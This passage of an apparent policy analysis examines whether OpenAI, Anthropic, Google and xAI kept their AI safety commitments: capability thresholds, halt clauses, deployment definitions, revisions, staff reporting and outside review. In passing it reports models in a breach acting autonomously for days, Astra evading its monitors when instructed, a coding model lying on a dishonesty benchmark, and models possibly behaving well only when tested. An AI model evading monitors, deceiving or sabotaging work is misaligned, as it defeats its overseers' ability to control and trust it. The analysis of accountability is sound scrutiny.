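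OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models had met the Critical definition. Its spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a review with outside advisers. On 7 August, OpenAI wrote that it had assessed Sol as High, but it gave no rating for the unreleased model involved in the breach. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had argued that if the incident didn't count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

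The breach also revived the February dispute, in which OpenAI had argued that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. But the models in the breach had reportedly operated on their own for days. Johnston asked Nolan where the safeguards were now. OpenAI could still have replied that running models in a test isn't "large-scale internal deployment", a phrase the framework also leaves undefined.

OpenAI's later disclosures support the purpose of the disputed requirement. OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had not covered every training run or other use in which models had access to tools. In September, it wrote that after retrospective testing it believed the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the breach. So the models used inside the company had weaker protections than the ones customers used.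 Whether OpenAI broke its commitment still depends on what it had meant by internal deployment.

In late August, OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor models during training and testing, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. The company had lobbied against the state's AI safety law a year earlier.

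### What OpenAI had to halt for Astra

Astra was not involved in the breach, but OpenAI's own tests soon raised the question of whether it was Critical. The company's announcements give this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July breach | Paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, and paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls |
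| 18 August | Disclosed the two-week pause, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while smaller-scale training continued |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical |
| 3 September | Released Astra |

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI linked the two-week pause to both the Hugging Face breach and its concerns about Astra, so the pause was not simply the halt that the framework requires for a Critical model.

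It is unclear when the duty to halt began. If it began only when OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, the date was 1 September, after most of the pauses had ended. But in February OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High only because it could not rule that level out. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets its legal obligations, says it has done this "out of an abundance of caution". If OpenAI had treated Astra the same way, the duty would have begun on 7 August. Either way, OpenAI had some duties before September, because the Preparedness Framework requires extra safeguards for models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical.

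"Further development" is also undefined. On the broadest reading, OpenAI had to stop all training and any other work that would make Astra more capable, but it allowed Astra training to continue where the work met the new security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development "as required" by its framework, but the word in the framework is "halt". By 19 August, the leading companies had settled on the word "pacing", and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

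A complete halt would also have hindered safety work. OpenAI had to run Astra to test its safeguards, and it gave priority to safety and alignment work when moving projects into more secure environments. An exception for testing would be sensible, but it's much harder to describe continued training as a halt in development, even if the training is smaller and more secure.

OpenAI's best defence is that the framework requires a halt only until the company has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not published such a standard when it adopted this wording in April 2025. The clause doesn't require it to publish the standard, get an outsider's approval or implement the safeguards before resuming development. Another part of the framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, but OpenAI also judges what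 is sufficient.

OpenAI could have met the duty to specify a standard by writing very little. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the company's existing High standard for misalignment, which says safeguards should "sufficiently minimize the risk" of a model escaping human control and causing severe harm. It calls this standard "super vague" because the same sentence could apply to any level of danger. If a Critical standard can be equally vague, OpenAI could end a halt by writing one sentence.

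On 18 August, OpenAI described stronger isolation for its research systems and a monitoring system that alerts staff to suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitored. OpenAI restarted the large training run after putting new safety and security requirements in place.

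These requirements could be read as the missing Critical standard. OpenAI would then have specified the standard before designating Astra, and the duty to halt would have ended before it formally began. But OpenAI did not call the requirements a Critical standard in its August announcement. On 1 September, four days after restarting the run, it published an account of the safeguards required for Critical capabilities. An outsider can't tell from these documents when OpenAI had specified enough to resume.

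In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. On 18 August it was still rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It designated Astra two weeks later, and neither that announcement nor the one for Astra's release mentions a revised framework. On 28 September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and wrote that it was "working on a framework to codify these practices".

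The revision does not seem to have come first. OpenAI had only forecast it, writing that it "expected" to make the revision, so it would be hard to call the delay a breach. But the delay meant the company had to apply the halt clause to Astra before explaining what the clause required.

OpenAI made every decision in this sequence, including the judgement that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release. It disclosed at release that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when testers instructed it to. A critic who wanted California to enforce the halt clause would also face the problem that OpenAI now names the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under California law. That document repeats the Critical definition for cybersecurity, but it has no clause requiring a halt and allows development to continue if OpenAI judges the remaining risk acceptable.

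### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the meaning of "deployment"

Google's dispute was about when a model counts as deployed. In the 2024 Seoul commitments, Google promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to be open with the public about how it was carrying out its commitments. On 25 March 2025, it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, labelled "experimental". The release came without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety test results. Within days, people could use the model with a free account. Google published the model card about three weeks after the release.

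Google said that it used experimental releases to gather feedback before a full launch, and that it had already tested the model for safety. It planned to publish the model card when the model became generally available.

In August 2025, sixty UK parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. They argued that calling a publicly accessible model experimental did not free Google from its obligations, and asked it to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that its models went through rigorous checks, including by the UK's AI Security Institute. But Google had given the institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the model's release in March.

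Google published the model card before general availability but three weeks after giving the public access, so whether it was late depends on which of these counts as deployment. The parliamentarians' definition, public access, makes more sense for a safety commitment, because someone who wants to misuse a model can do so whether or not the company calls it experimental. A different rule might be justified if a company gave access only to a few hundred chosen testers, but Google had opened the model to everyone.

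Defining "deployment" would not have settled the whole dispute, though. Google said it had tested the model before releasing it, so it may have kept its promise to assess risks first on either definition. The parliamentarians' stronger complaint was that the public couldn't see the results, but the Seoul commitments set no deadline for publishing them. The parliamentarians could have shown a breach only if Google had promised to publish a model card by the day the public got access. There was also no adjudicator to decide between their accusation and Google's answer.

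A similar argument arose in February 2026 over Deep Think, a mode of Google's Gemini 3 for difficult reasoning problems. Google had committed to new evaluations when an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, that the updated Deep Think scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later said that Google had carried out additional evaluations.

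A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model all along. That seems plausible, but the release alone doesn't prove it. The increase in the score was surely material, but if Google ran the additional evaluations in time, it may have kept its promise. As with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google had committed to test the model but not to publish the results by a set date, so outsiders had to rely on its word.

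### xAI's missed deadline

A promise with a date is much easier to judge. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, published a draft safety framework to meet the Seoul deadline of February 2025 and gave itself three months to replace it. It missed its own May deadline and didn't publish a fuller framework until August.

xAI clearly missed the May deadline it had set itself for replacing the draft. Someone could perhaps argue that the draft was enough to meet the earlier February deadline, although Gallagher reports that it consisted largely of placeholders. Gallagher calls the August version six months late, counting from February; counting from May, it was three months late. On either count, an outsider could establish the breach by checking xAI's website after the deadline, but this would not show whether xAI's models were dangerous.

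The new framework required a dishonesty rate below 50 percent on the MASK benchmark, and this limit led to an argument within a week. xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9 percent of the time. xAI said the limit did not apply because this was a coding model. Gallagher disagreed because coding models often act on their own, which may make their dishonesty more dangerous. Neither side disputed the score or the limit itself, and xAI could have prevented the argument by listing the kinds of model the limit covered.

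## Required safeguards, exceptions and the power to revise

Even when a company agrees that its model has crossed a capability threshold, outsiders may not know what the company must do next. Its commitment may not specify how strong the safeguards must be, an exception may exempt the company, or the company may revise the commitment before the requirement takes effect.

### How strong the safeguards must be

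OpenAI promises not to release a model with High capability until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It defines severe harm as an outcome that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but doesn't specify how small the remaining chance of such harm must be. When OpenAI announced this version in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it promised stronger requirements for what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice, but the detail in the framework is mostly about procedure. Staff write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways a release could lead to severe harm, matches each with safeguards, and estimates the risk that remains. As with capability thresholds, the Safety Advisory Group then makes a recommendation and OpenAI's leadership decides.

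One step in this procedure resembles a rule. For each safeguard, staff choose a way to measure how well it works and an "efficacy threshold" it must reach. If they decided that a filter had to block 99 percent of test attacks and it blocked 90, anyone who knew both figures could see that it had failed. But OpenAI doesn't give such figures in the framework, and it warns readers not to treat its examples as a "definitive checklist".

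It would be easiest to show that OpenAI had skipped a step, such as producing a Safeguards Report before releasing a High model. It would be harder to show that the safeguards were too weak. Suppose OpenAI argues that nobody can get dangerous help from a model because it resists jailbreaks (prompts that get around its refusals), and a researcher then publishes a jailbreak that works reliably. This refutes the claim about refusals, but OpenAI could reply that its monitoring would catch anyone using the jailbreak before they did serious harm. The researcher would then have to defeat the monitoring as well.

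A year without a catastrophe is weak evidence about whether the safeguards are adequate. If critics think the safeguards leave a 10 percent chance of catastrophe each year and the company thinks 1 percent, such a year has a probability of 90 percent on the critics' estimate and 99 percent on the company's. This favours the company's estimate by a factor of only 1.1. Ten such years in a row would favour it by a factor of about 2.6, but by then the models and safeguards would have changed.

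Anthropic's equivalent phrase is "a strong argument". Version 3.4 of its policy has a recommendation for every developer whose model can help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The developer should make a strong argument that small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, either by using its products or by stealing the model. Anthropic expects to meet this recommendation for some thresholds but doesn't guarantee that it will for any, so a weak argument from Anthropic would not usually be a breach. Anthropic acknowledges that one developer's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's".

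Still, a written argument gives critics specific claims to challenge. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its case on misaligned models into eight claims. One is that it is "very unlikely" that a model has a severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Anthropic supports this with four narrower claims, based on its earlier models, its experiments with deliberately bad training, its actual training methods and its tests of the models. From each, it concludes only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together, the four can support the stronger conclusion, but only if they wouldn't all fail for the same reason. A critic who found such a reason, for example that a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, would weaken the argument, but people could still disagree about whether it was strong enough.

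Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework uses a similar idea, the safety case, which is a reasoned argument that the company has reduced a model's severe risks to an acceptable level. An outsider could point to a missing argument or a false premise here too, but Google decides what level of risk is acceptable.

A company can make this kind of wording firmer by tying it to something that already exists. Anthropic says it will keep filters "at least as robust as" its first Constitutional Classifiers, which screen what users ask and what the model answers. A tester with access to both sets of filters could run the same attacks against each and compare how many got through. This would show whether Anthropic had let the filters get worse, though not whether the old ones were good enough.

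### Exceptions for what rivals do

OpenAI's framework includes an exception for the case where another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability and doesn't use comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower its own safeguards in that area of capability, on three conditions:

- OpenAI assesses that lowering them doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
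- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to validate this.

Critics objected to the clause as soon as OpenAI published it. According to Fortune (2025), they focused on a line saying "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The full clause is narrower than this line suggests because it doesn't let OpenAI lower its safeguards to the rival's level, though one such release by a single rival is enough to trigger it.

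Outsiders could verify only part of this. They could look for a public acknowledgement, but if they found none, they couldn't tell whether OpenAI had kept its safeguards or quietly lowered them. To compare two companies' safeguards, they would need inside knowledge of both and a way to weigh better filters at one against better protection from theft at the other. A breach of the condition about overall risk would be even harder to prove, because the condition depends on what OpenAI assesses, and showing that the assessment was wrong would not show that the company broke the condition.

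Rivals' conduct can also affect the outcome without the exception. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' models, including public evidence about their safeguards. If dangerous models are already widely available, the group could decide that weaker safeguards are sufficient for OpenAI's models. OpenAI would then not have adjusted its requirements, at least on paper, so it could argue that it had nothing to acknowledge.

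OpenAI may relax one of its duties if a rival is careless, whereas Anthropic takes on certain duties only when its rivals are behind or behaving well. An appendix to Anthropic's policy sets out three scenarios. In the table, a "highly capable" model is one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated research.

| Scenario | What Anthropic must know | What it then promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, and there is "clear evidence" that no competitor soon will | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and release as needed while it still believes it has a significant lead |
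| Competitors have strong safety measures | There is "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument for safety | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it does |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | There is "strong evidence" that the safeguard is significantly better and that Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

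The scenarios leave out the case where Anthropic and a careless competitor both have highly capable models. Neither promise to delay applies then, because Anthropic isn't in the lead and its competitors don't all have strong safety measures. This is deliberate, since Anthropic believes that stopping alone in such a race could make the world less safe. But people worried about a race would most want a company to be bound in this situation.

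The promises to delay also let Anthropic go ahead when the evidence is unclear, because it has to delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about companies that keep their work secret. Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information and will have to use its "best judgment". To show a breach, an outsider would need to know what rivals were building and what Anthropic knew about it. With thresholds, by contrast, Anthropic has sometimes treated one as crossed when it couldn't rule out the danger, so poor evidence led to more safeguards.

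These promises stopped being hypothetical in November 2026. According to Zinner (2026) in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic stated in an amended share prospectus that it had determined it met the automated research threshold. It based this determination on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

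Zinner observes that both statements can be true, since one is about a model and the other about where the company's research is going. But the appendix refers to highly capable models, so it is unclear whether a finding about the company's overall progress triggers it. Such a finding might be enough, because the "in the lead" scenario covers models that Anthropic "will imminently develop". The scenario would then apply only if Anthropic had clear evidence that nobody else was close.

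Outsiders with unusual access were able to check the part of this condition about Anthropic's own models. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, Anthropic shared a private version of the report and much other unpublished data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. To check the part about competitors, reviewers would need similar access to every leading company.

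### Narrowing the ASL-3 security standard

A company can also change its obligations by amending its commitment. Until 2026, Anthropic organised its policy around AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, each a set of safeguards for models of a certain capability. ASL-3 was mainly meant to stop people with modest resources from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons, and it included a security standard to prevent theft of the model's weights.

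On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote listing the attackers its security standard did not have to stop. The only insiders the earlier version explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for or under pressure from a capable foreign state. The new version excluded all state-compromised insiders, as well as sophisticated insiders acting for themselves. On 22 May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and applied ASL-3 for the first time.

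Anthropic called this a minor revision and gave reasons for it. For biological weapons, it was concerned about large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which it thought was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak than from theft. It also argued that few employees would be able to steal a model, so they didn't much affect the risk. For automated research, it was concerned that AI systems would sabotage work inside the company, which mostly doesn't depend on anyone stealing them.

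These reasons concern the danger, and people can assess them on their merits. The argument about large numbers of users is the weakest, because one insider who stole the weights and posted them online could give everyone an unguarded model. The argument about AI sabotage is better. But neither explains why Anthropic made the change in the week before the standard first applied. Anthropic might have found a mistake while checking the standard line by line before first using it, or it might have found that it couldn't meet the old wording in time. Outsiders can't tell which, because Anthropic doesn't publish enough about its security to show whether it could have met the earlier wording.

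Anthropic did not break its commitment as written, because the amended version was in force when it released Opus 4. If it had promised that amendments would apply only to models it began training afterwards, the March wording would have applied to Opus 4, and Anthropic would have had to either protect against those insiders or delay the release.

Anthropic had made similar changes before. In October 2024, it replaced detailed lists of ASL-3 safeguards with descriptions of the outcome they should achieve, saying it expected safeguards to improve. It also turned its threshold for autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help, into a "checkpoint" that led to more testing and faster preparation but no longer triggered stricter safeguards automatically. Anthropic said it no longer thought the replication abilities were dangerous enough to need ASL-3.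 In March 2025, seven weeks before it activated ASL-3, it dropped a promise to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below, saying capabilities had turned out not to come in neat levels. Any of these reasons may be right, but together the changes left fewer requirements that an outsider could check.

### The 2026 rewrite and the end of the pause commitment

In May 2025, Anthropic still described its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models" capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. Anthropic removed that commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations unilaterally.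 It also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals and a series of Risk Reports.

Anthropic gave several reasons:

- The thresholds had proved ambiguous, so it was hard to use them to persuade other companies or governments to act.
- Governments had moved slowly and had come to care more about competitiveness than safety.
- Some of the safeguards it had in mind for later levels might be impossible for one company. It cited a RAND study that called the highest of its security levels for model weights "currently not possible".
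- If one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

Anthropic considered defining the later levels so loosely that it could easily comply, but thought this would defeat their purpose. It preferred to admit that it could no longer make the promise, which is more honest than keeping a strong promise and quietly weakening what it requires. However, Anthropic removed the duty in anticipation of a problem, acknowledging that the situation in which it would pause while reckless competitors went ahead "has not yet arisen".

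Anthropic could have dealt with the same problem through an exception. Earlier versions of the policy already had one, which let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to regulate. Anthropic therefore had to have the required safeguards unless it could point to such a developer. Under the new appendix, it has to delay only if it can establish that its rivals are far behind or careful. This means that when nobody knows what the rivals are doing, Anthropic no longer has to pause, as it would have under the old wording.

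Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and had pushed for the change, defended it in a post on LessWrong. He pointed out that the policy had always been open to revision and had included a warning that Anthropic might loosen it if competitors didn't adopt similar rules. He also thought some of the old requirements distorted the company's safety work by directing effort to what they required when something else would have reduced risk more. But he accepted that many people had understood the old policy as a firm promise to pause, and that Anthropic was partly responsible for this.

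Zvi Mowshowitz objected that people had relied on that understanding. If a company drops a commitment once keeping it looks burdensome, he argued, others have little reason to trust its next one. The two could agree on nearly every fact about the text and still disagree, because Karnofsky was mostly asking which policy would now reduce risk, while Mowshowitz was asking how far people could trust Anthropic's commitments. Karnofsky's point about the amendment clause counters the accusation that Anthropic broke the letter of its policy. It is a weaker reply to Mowshowitz, because people have little reason to rely on a promise that a company can withdraw at any time.

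Some of the goals that replaced the old commitment are easier to check. In February 2026, Anthropic set a Roadmap goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks that did at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run between April and September. Anthropic calls such goals public targets and not "hard commitments", but this one had a deadline and a test. A failure to meet it would therefore have been easier for an outsider to spot than a failure to keep risk within "acceptable levels".

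The Risk Reports are more binding, but they have a loophole. Anthropic must publish one every three to six months and explain whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. When it describes a safeguard in a report, it promises to keep its practice in line with the description "or track and report noteworthy changes". Anthropic could therefore weaken a safeguard and still comply by reporting the change. It adds only that it "should make a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase risk.

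Anthropic has removed its pause commitment but has still paused. It clarified in version 3.1 that it could still do so whenever it thought this appropriate. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November 2026 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could catch up. According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), the company also adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

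In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), described such steps as voluntary ones that the company hoped "to formalize over time". On 2 December, Anthropic still listed the July version of its policy as current, so ending the pause would not breach the policy. The pause supports Anthropic's claim that it could slow down without a binding commitment. It doesn't show that the company would slow down when it had more to lose, which is the situation the old commitment was meant for.

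### When a revision amounts to a breach

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, propose changes to it. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of the directors. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and record the differences. An outsider can easily check whether the company followed these steps. But the procedure doesn't require advance notice, so the company could publish a weaker safeguard and release a model under it on the same day.

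When a company weakens a safety commitment, its reason for the change is a more useful test of breach than whether it followed the amendment procedure. A company can revise a promise and still serve its purpose if it has learned that a danger is smaller than it thought or that a safeguard doesn't work. But if it removes a duty because the duty is about to apply and would be burdensome, it has done what the promise was supposed to prevent, even if the board approved the change. If procedure were the only test, a company with a power to revise could never break a promise that it had time to amend. Treating every weakening as a breach would also cause problems, because companies couldn't correct mistakes without breaking their promises and would learn to promise very little at the start.

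Outsiders can't see motives, but they can check when a company made a change, whether the change made the duty less demanding, and whether the stated reason concerns the danger or the burden of complying. The timing of the ASL-3 amendment looks bad, but its reasons look better. The 2026 rewrite has better timing, since Anthropic made it before reaching the later levels, but weaker reasons, since Anthropic justified it partly by what one company could achieve. Anthropic says of its Roadmap that it will "strive to avoid" making goals less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve them", and the rewrite comes close to doing that. Anthropic's defence would be that it also had another reason, which is that pausing alone might do no good.

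OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, and *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) linked this to Astra nearing the Critical threshold. A company in this position learns a lot from studying a real model, and may write a better standard than it could have a year before. It also knows by then which standards its model would fail. Publishing the old text, the new text and the test results the company had seen before the revision would let outsiders judge which kind of knowledge influenced the new standard more.

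### Scoring what companies promise and do

Several research groups have tried to measure how much freedom these documents leave. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, Coggins and colleagues (2025) classified what the framework demands, encourages, discourages, refuses or allows, and compared its coverage with a large public catalogue of AI risks. They found that it calls for evaluating only a small minority of those risks and allows OpenAI's chief executive to release models with highly dangerous capabilities.

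The title is a strong claim about a document in which OpenAI uses the word "require" many times. The claim rests on the difference between a requirement and a guarantee. The Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations, and OpenAI states that its leadership can reject them. A release against the group's advice could therefore follow the decision-making rules while breaking the promise to minimise risk sufficiently. The study shows what the text permits but can't show how often, if ever, OpenAI's leaders have overruled the group.

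Stelling and colleagues scored 12 company frameworks at between 8 and 35 percent. A framework that combined the best practices from all 12 would have scored 52 percent, so most companies could write much firmer policies by copying one another, without waiting for better science. But the criteria come from older industries such as aviation, which have long records of accidents to learn from, and the low scores are partly due to how little anyone knows about the risks of advanced AI.

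*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scores the conduct of 16 companies against eight commitments that companies made to the US government in 2023, on matters such as testing models and protecting their weights. The scores come from applying a detailed rubric to what each company had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. For the security of model weights, the average was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

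A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence of the protection. The company may still have protected its models, since companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail. The researchers also had to write the breach criteria themselves, because the 2023 commitments were too vague to score directly. A company with a poor result could object that it had never agreed to be judged by those criteria, and nobody could cite a text that proved it wrong.

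## Who decides whether a commitment was broken

Anyone could see that xAI had missed its own deadline by checking its website and the date, so it hardly mattered whether a critic, a regulator or an xAI employee did the checking. The choice of judge matters much more when the question is whether OpenAI's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk, because the judge also has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

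A company that picks its own adjudicator gains little from the choice if the criterion's wording settles most cases, and a lot if it leaves many open. Suppose a strict adjudicator and a lenient one judge the same 100 cases and differ only where the wording leaves the answer open. They can disagree about at most five cases if the wording settles 95, but up to 60 if it settles 40.

Whoever judges whether a company broke a promise has to establish what the company did and what the promise meant. Outsiders have recently gained more chances to check what companies did, but companies still decide almost entirely by themselves what their promises meant. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, an investigator with full access to OpenAI could have confirmed which safeguards the company had, but people would still have disagreed about whether it had promised more.

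### Who decides inside the companies

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group depends on the leadership it advises. Under the company's framework, the leadership (the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates) appoints members for one-year terms, may reappoint them, and chooses the chair, who makes the group's final decisions when needed. The leadership can also act without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". A member who often objects to releases could therefore lose the seat within a year, or the leadership could go ahead despite the objections.

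The board is a stronger check, at least on paper. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. But OpenAI doesn't commit the board to reviewing any particular release. The Safety Advisory Group decides whether an ambiguous case falls under the framework, but OpenAI names nobody to interpret the rest of the wording.

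Under Anthropic's policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". The officer also proposes changes to the policy, approves decisions to develop or release models, and receives reports of possible noncompliance. If an employee complains that a release broke the policy, the officer may have approved that release and may also make the final decision about what the disputed clause means.

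The officer and the chief executive together decide whether a Risk Report's assessment is adequate and what the company will develop or release. They then send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Normally neither body has to approve the report, but both must if the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, meaning the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. The extra approval makes sense here because a company with careless rivals could use that argument to excuse almost anything.

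Google DeepMind also keeps the decision inside the company. Under its 2025 frameworks, a model that has reached a critical capability level can become generally available only after an internal governance body finds its safety case adequate. The February 2025 version listed three councils that might approve the company's response to a warning score, including its AGI Safety Council, but only as examples, so a reader couldn't tell which council would rule on a given model.

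There are good reasons to have someone inside the company decide first: insiders have the evidence and can act quickly. When OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, it had reached that conclusion the night before, from tests run over the previous few days. An outside panel that needed a month to convene could not have decided whether to restrict Astra that week. It could still have judged afterwards whether OpenAI had done what it promised. That question is less urgent, and OpenAI has more reason to favour itself in answering it.

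The staff who gather the evidence work for the company too. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI says the team still exists. Either way, OpenAI's framework doesn't specify which team must prepare reports for the Safety Advisory Group, so the company could reorganise that work without violating the framework's text.

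### Staff reports and a company's verdict on itself

Employees are often the only people who could notice that a company has skipped a test or misdescribed a safeguard. Both OpenAI and Anthropic invite employees to report possible violations, but Anthropic commits to much more about what happens after a report.

| | OpenAI's framework | Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Any employee | Any member of staff, anonymously if they wish |
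| Who receives the report | Left to a separate policy on raising concerns | A choice of recipients, including the Responsible Scaling Officer and an executive who doesn't report to the officer; a board member is among them if the report is about the officer |
| What the company must do | Track the report, investigate "appropriately" and correct any violation it confirms | Investigate promptly, correct any violation it confirms and document the findings |
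| What the board learns | Not specified | Quarterly updates on all reports, and prompt notice of any confirmed violation that involves a material safety risk |
| What the public learns | Not specified | Anthropic "may" give public notice of such a violation |

Anthropic also promises to protect people from retaliation if they report a possible violation, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly. According to its update log, Anthropic expanded the reporting channels in early 2026 and added a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation. At least 200 employees see each unredacted Risk Report, so any of them could compare it with what they know. OpenAI's employees can request a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, with limits on highly sensitive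 information.

These channels work best for reporting facts. If an employee reports that a required test never took place, investigators can check whether it did. An employee who thinks a safety argument was too weak to count as "strong" is challenging a judgement that management itself may have made.

In October 2024, Anthropic published the results of a review of its own compliance. It found four shortfalls:

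- It had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month interval ended.
- It had replaced the placeholder tasks for testing autonomy without updating the policy, which on one reading required an update.
- Some tests lacked basic ways of getting the best out of a model, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
- Tests in one area were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy described, a sixfold increase in scale.

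Anthropic deserves credit for this, because outsiders would have struggled to discover the last two. It also shows how much a company controls when it judges itself. Anthropic itself found that all four posed minimal risk, concluded that its policy needed more flexibility and its compliance tracking needed work, and then relaxed requirements it had fallen short of. The new version doubled the testing interval to six months and dropped the fixed margin. Both changes may well have been right, since Anthropic said the delay had improved the late tests, and its methods could not measure the margin with confidence.

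### What outside reviewers can judge

Anthropic's current policy adds a third-party compliance review about once a year. Anthropic commissions the review, which covers the policy's "main procedural commitments" but not "substantive outcomes". A reviewer could check, for instance, whether Anthropic published its Risk Reports on time and sent them to the board, but would not judge whether the reports' arguments were sound. A company could therefore follow every required step, make a bad decision and still pass the review. Anthropic doesn't promise to publish the findings. As of May 2026, its update log gave the results of only one compliance review, which Anthropic carried out itself in 2024.

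External review of the Risk Reports does deal with substance. A reviewer assesses the reasoning, states any disagreement with the main claims and judges whether the redactions are reasonable. Anthropic must arrange such a review when two conditions both hold:

- The report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automated research.
- The report is "significantly redacted", meaning that the public version leaves out so much that a reader couldn't meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions.

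Anthropic alone decides whether the first condition holds. The second holds if any one of the officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust judges that the description fits. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request a review of any Risk Report, whether or not the two conditions hold, and it must approve the choice of reviewers. Management therefore can't block a review simply by denying that a model is highly capable, if the Trust is willing to request one. However, a review requested by the Trust may stay private.

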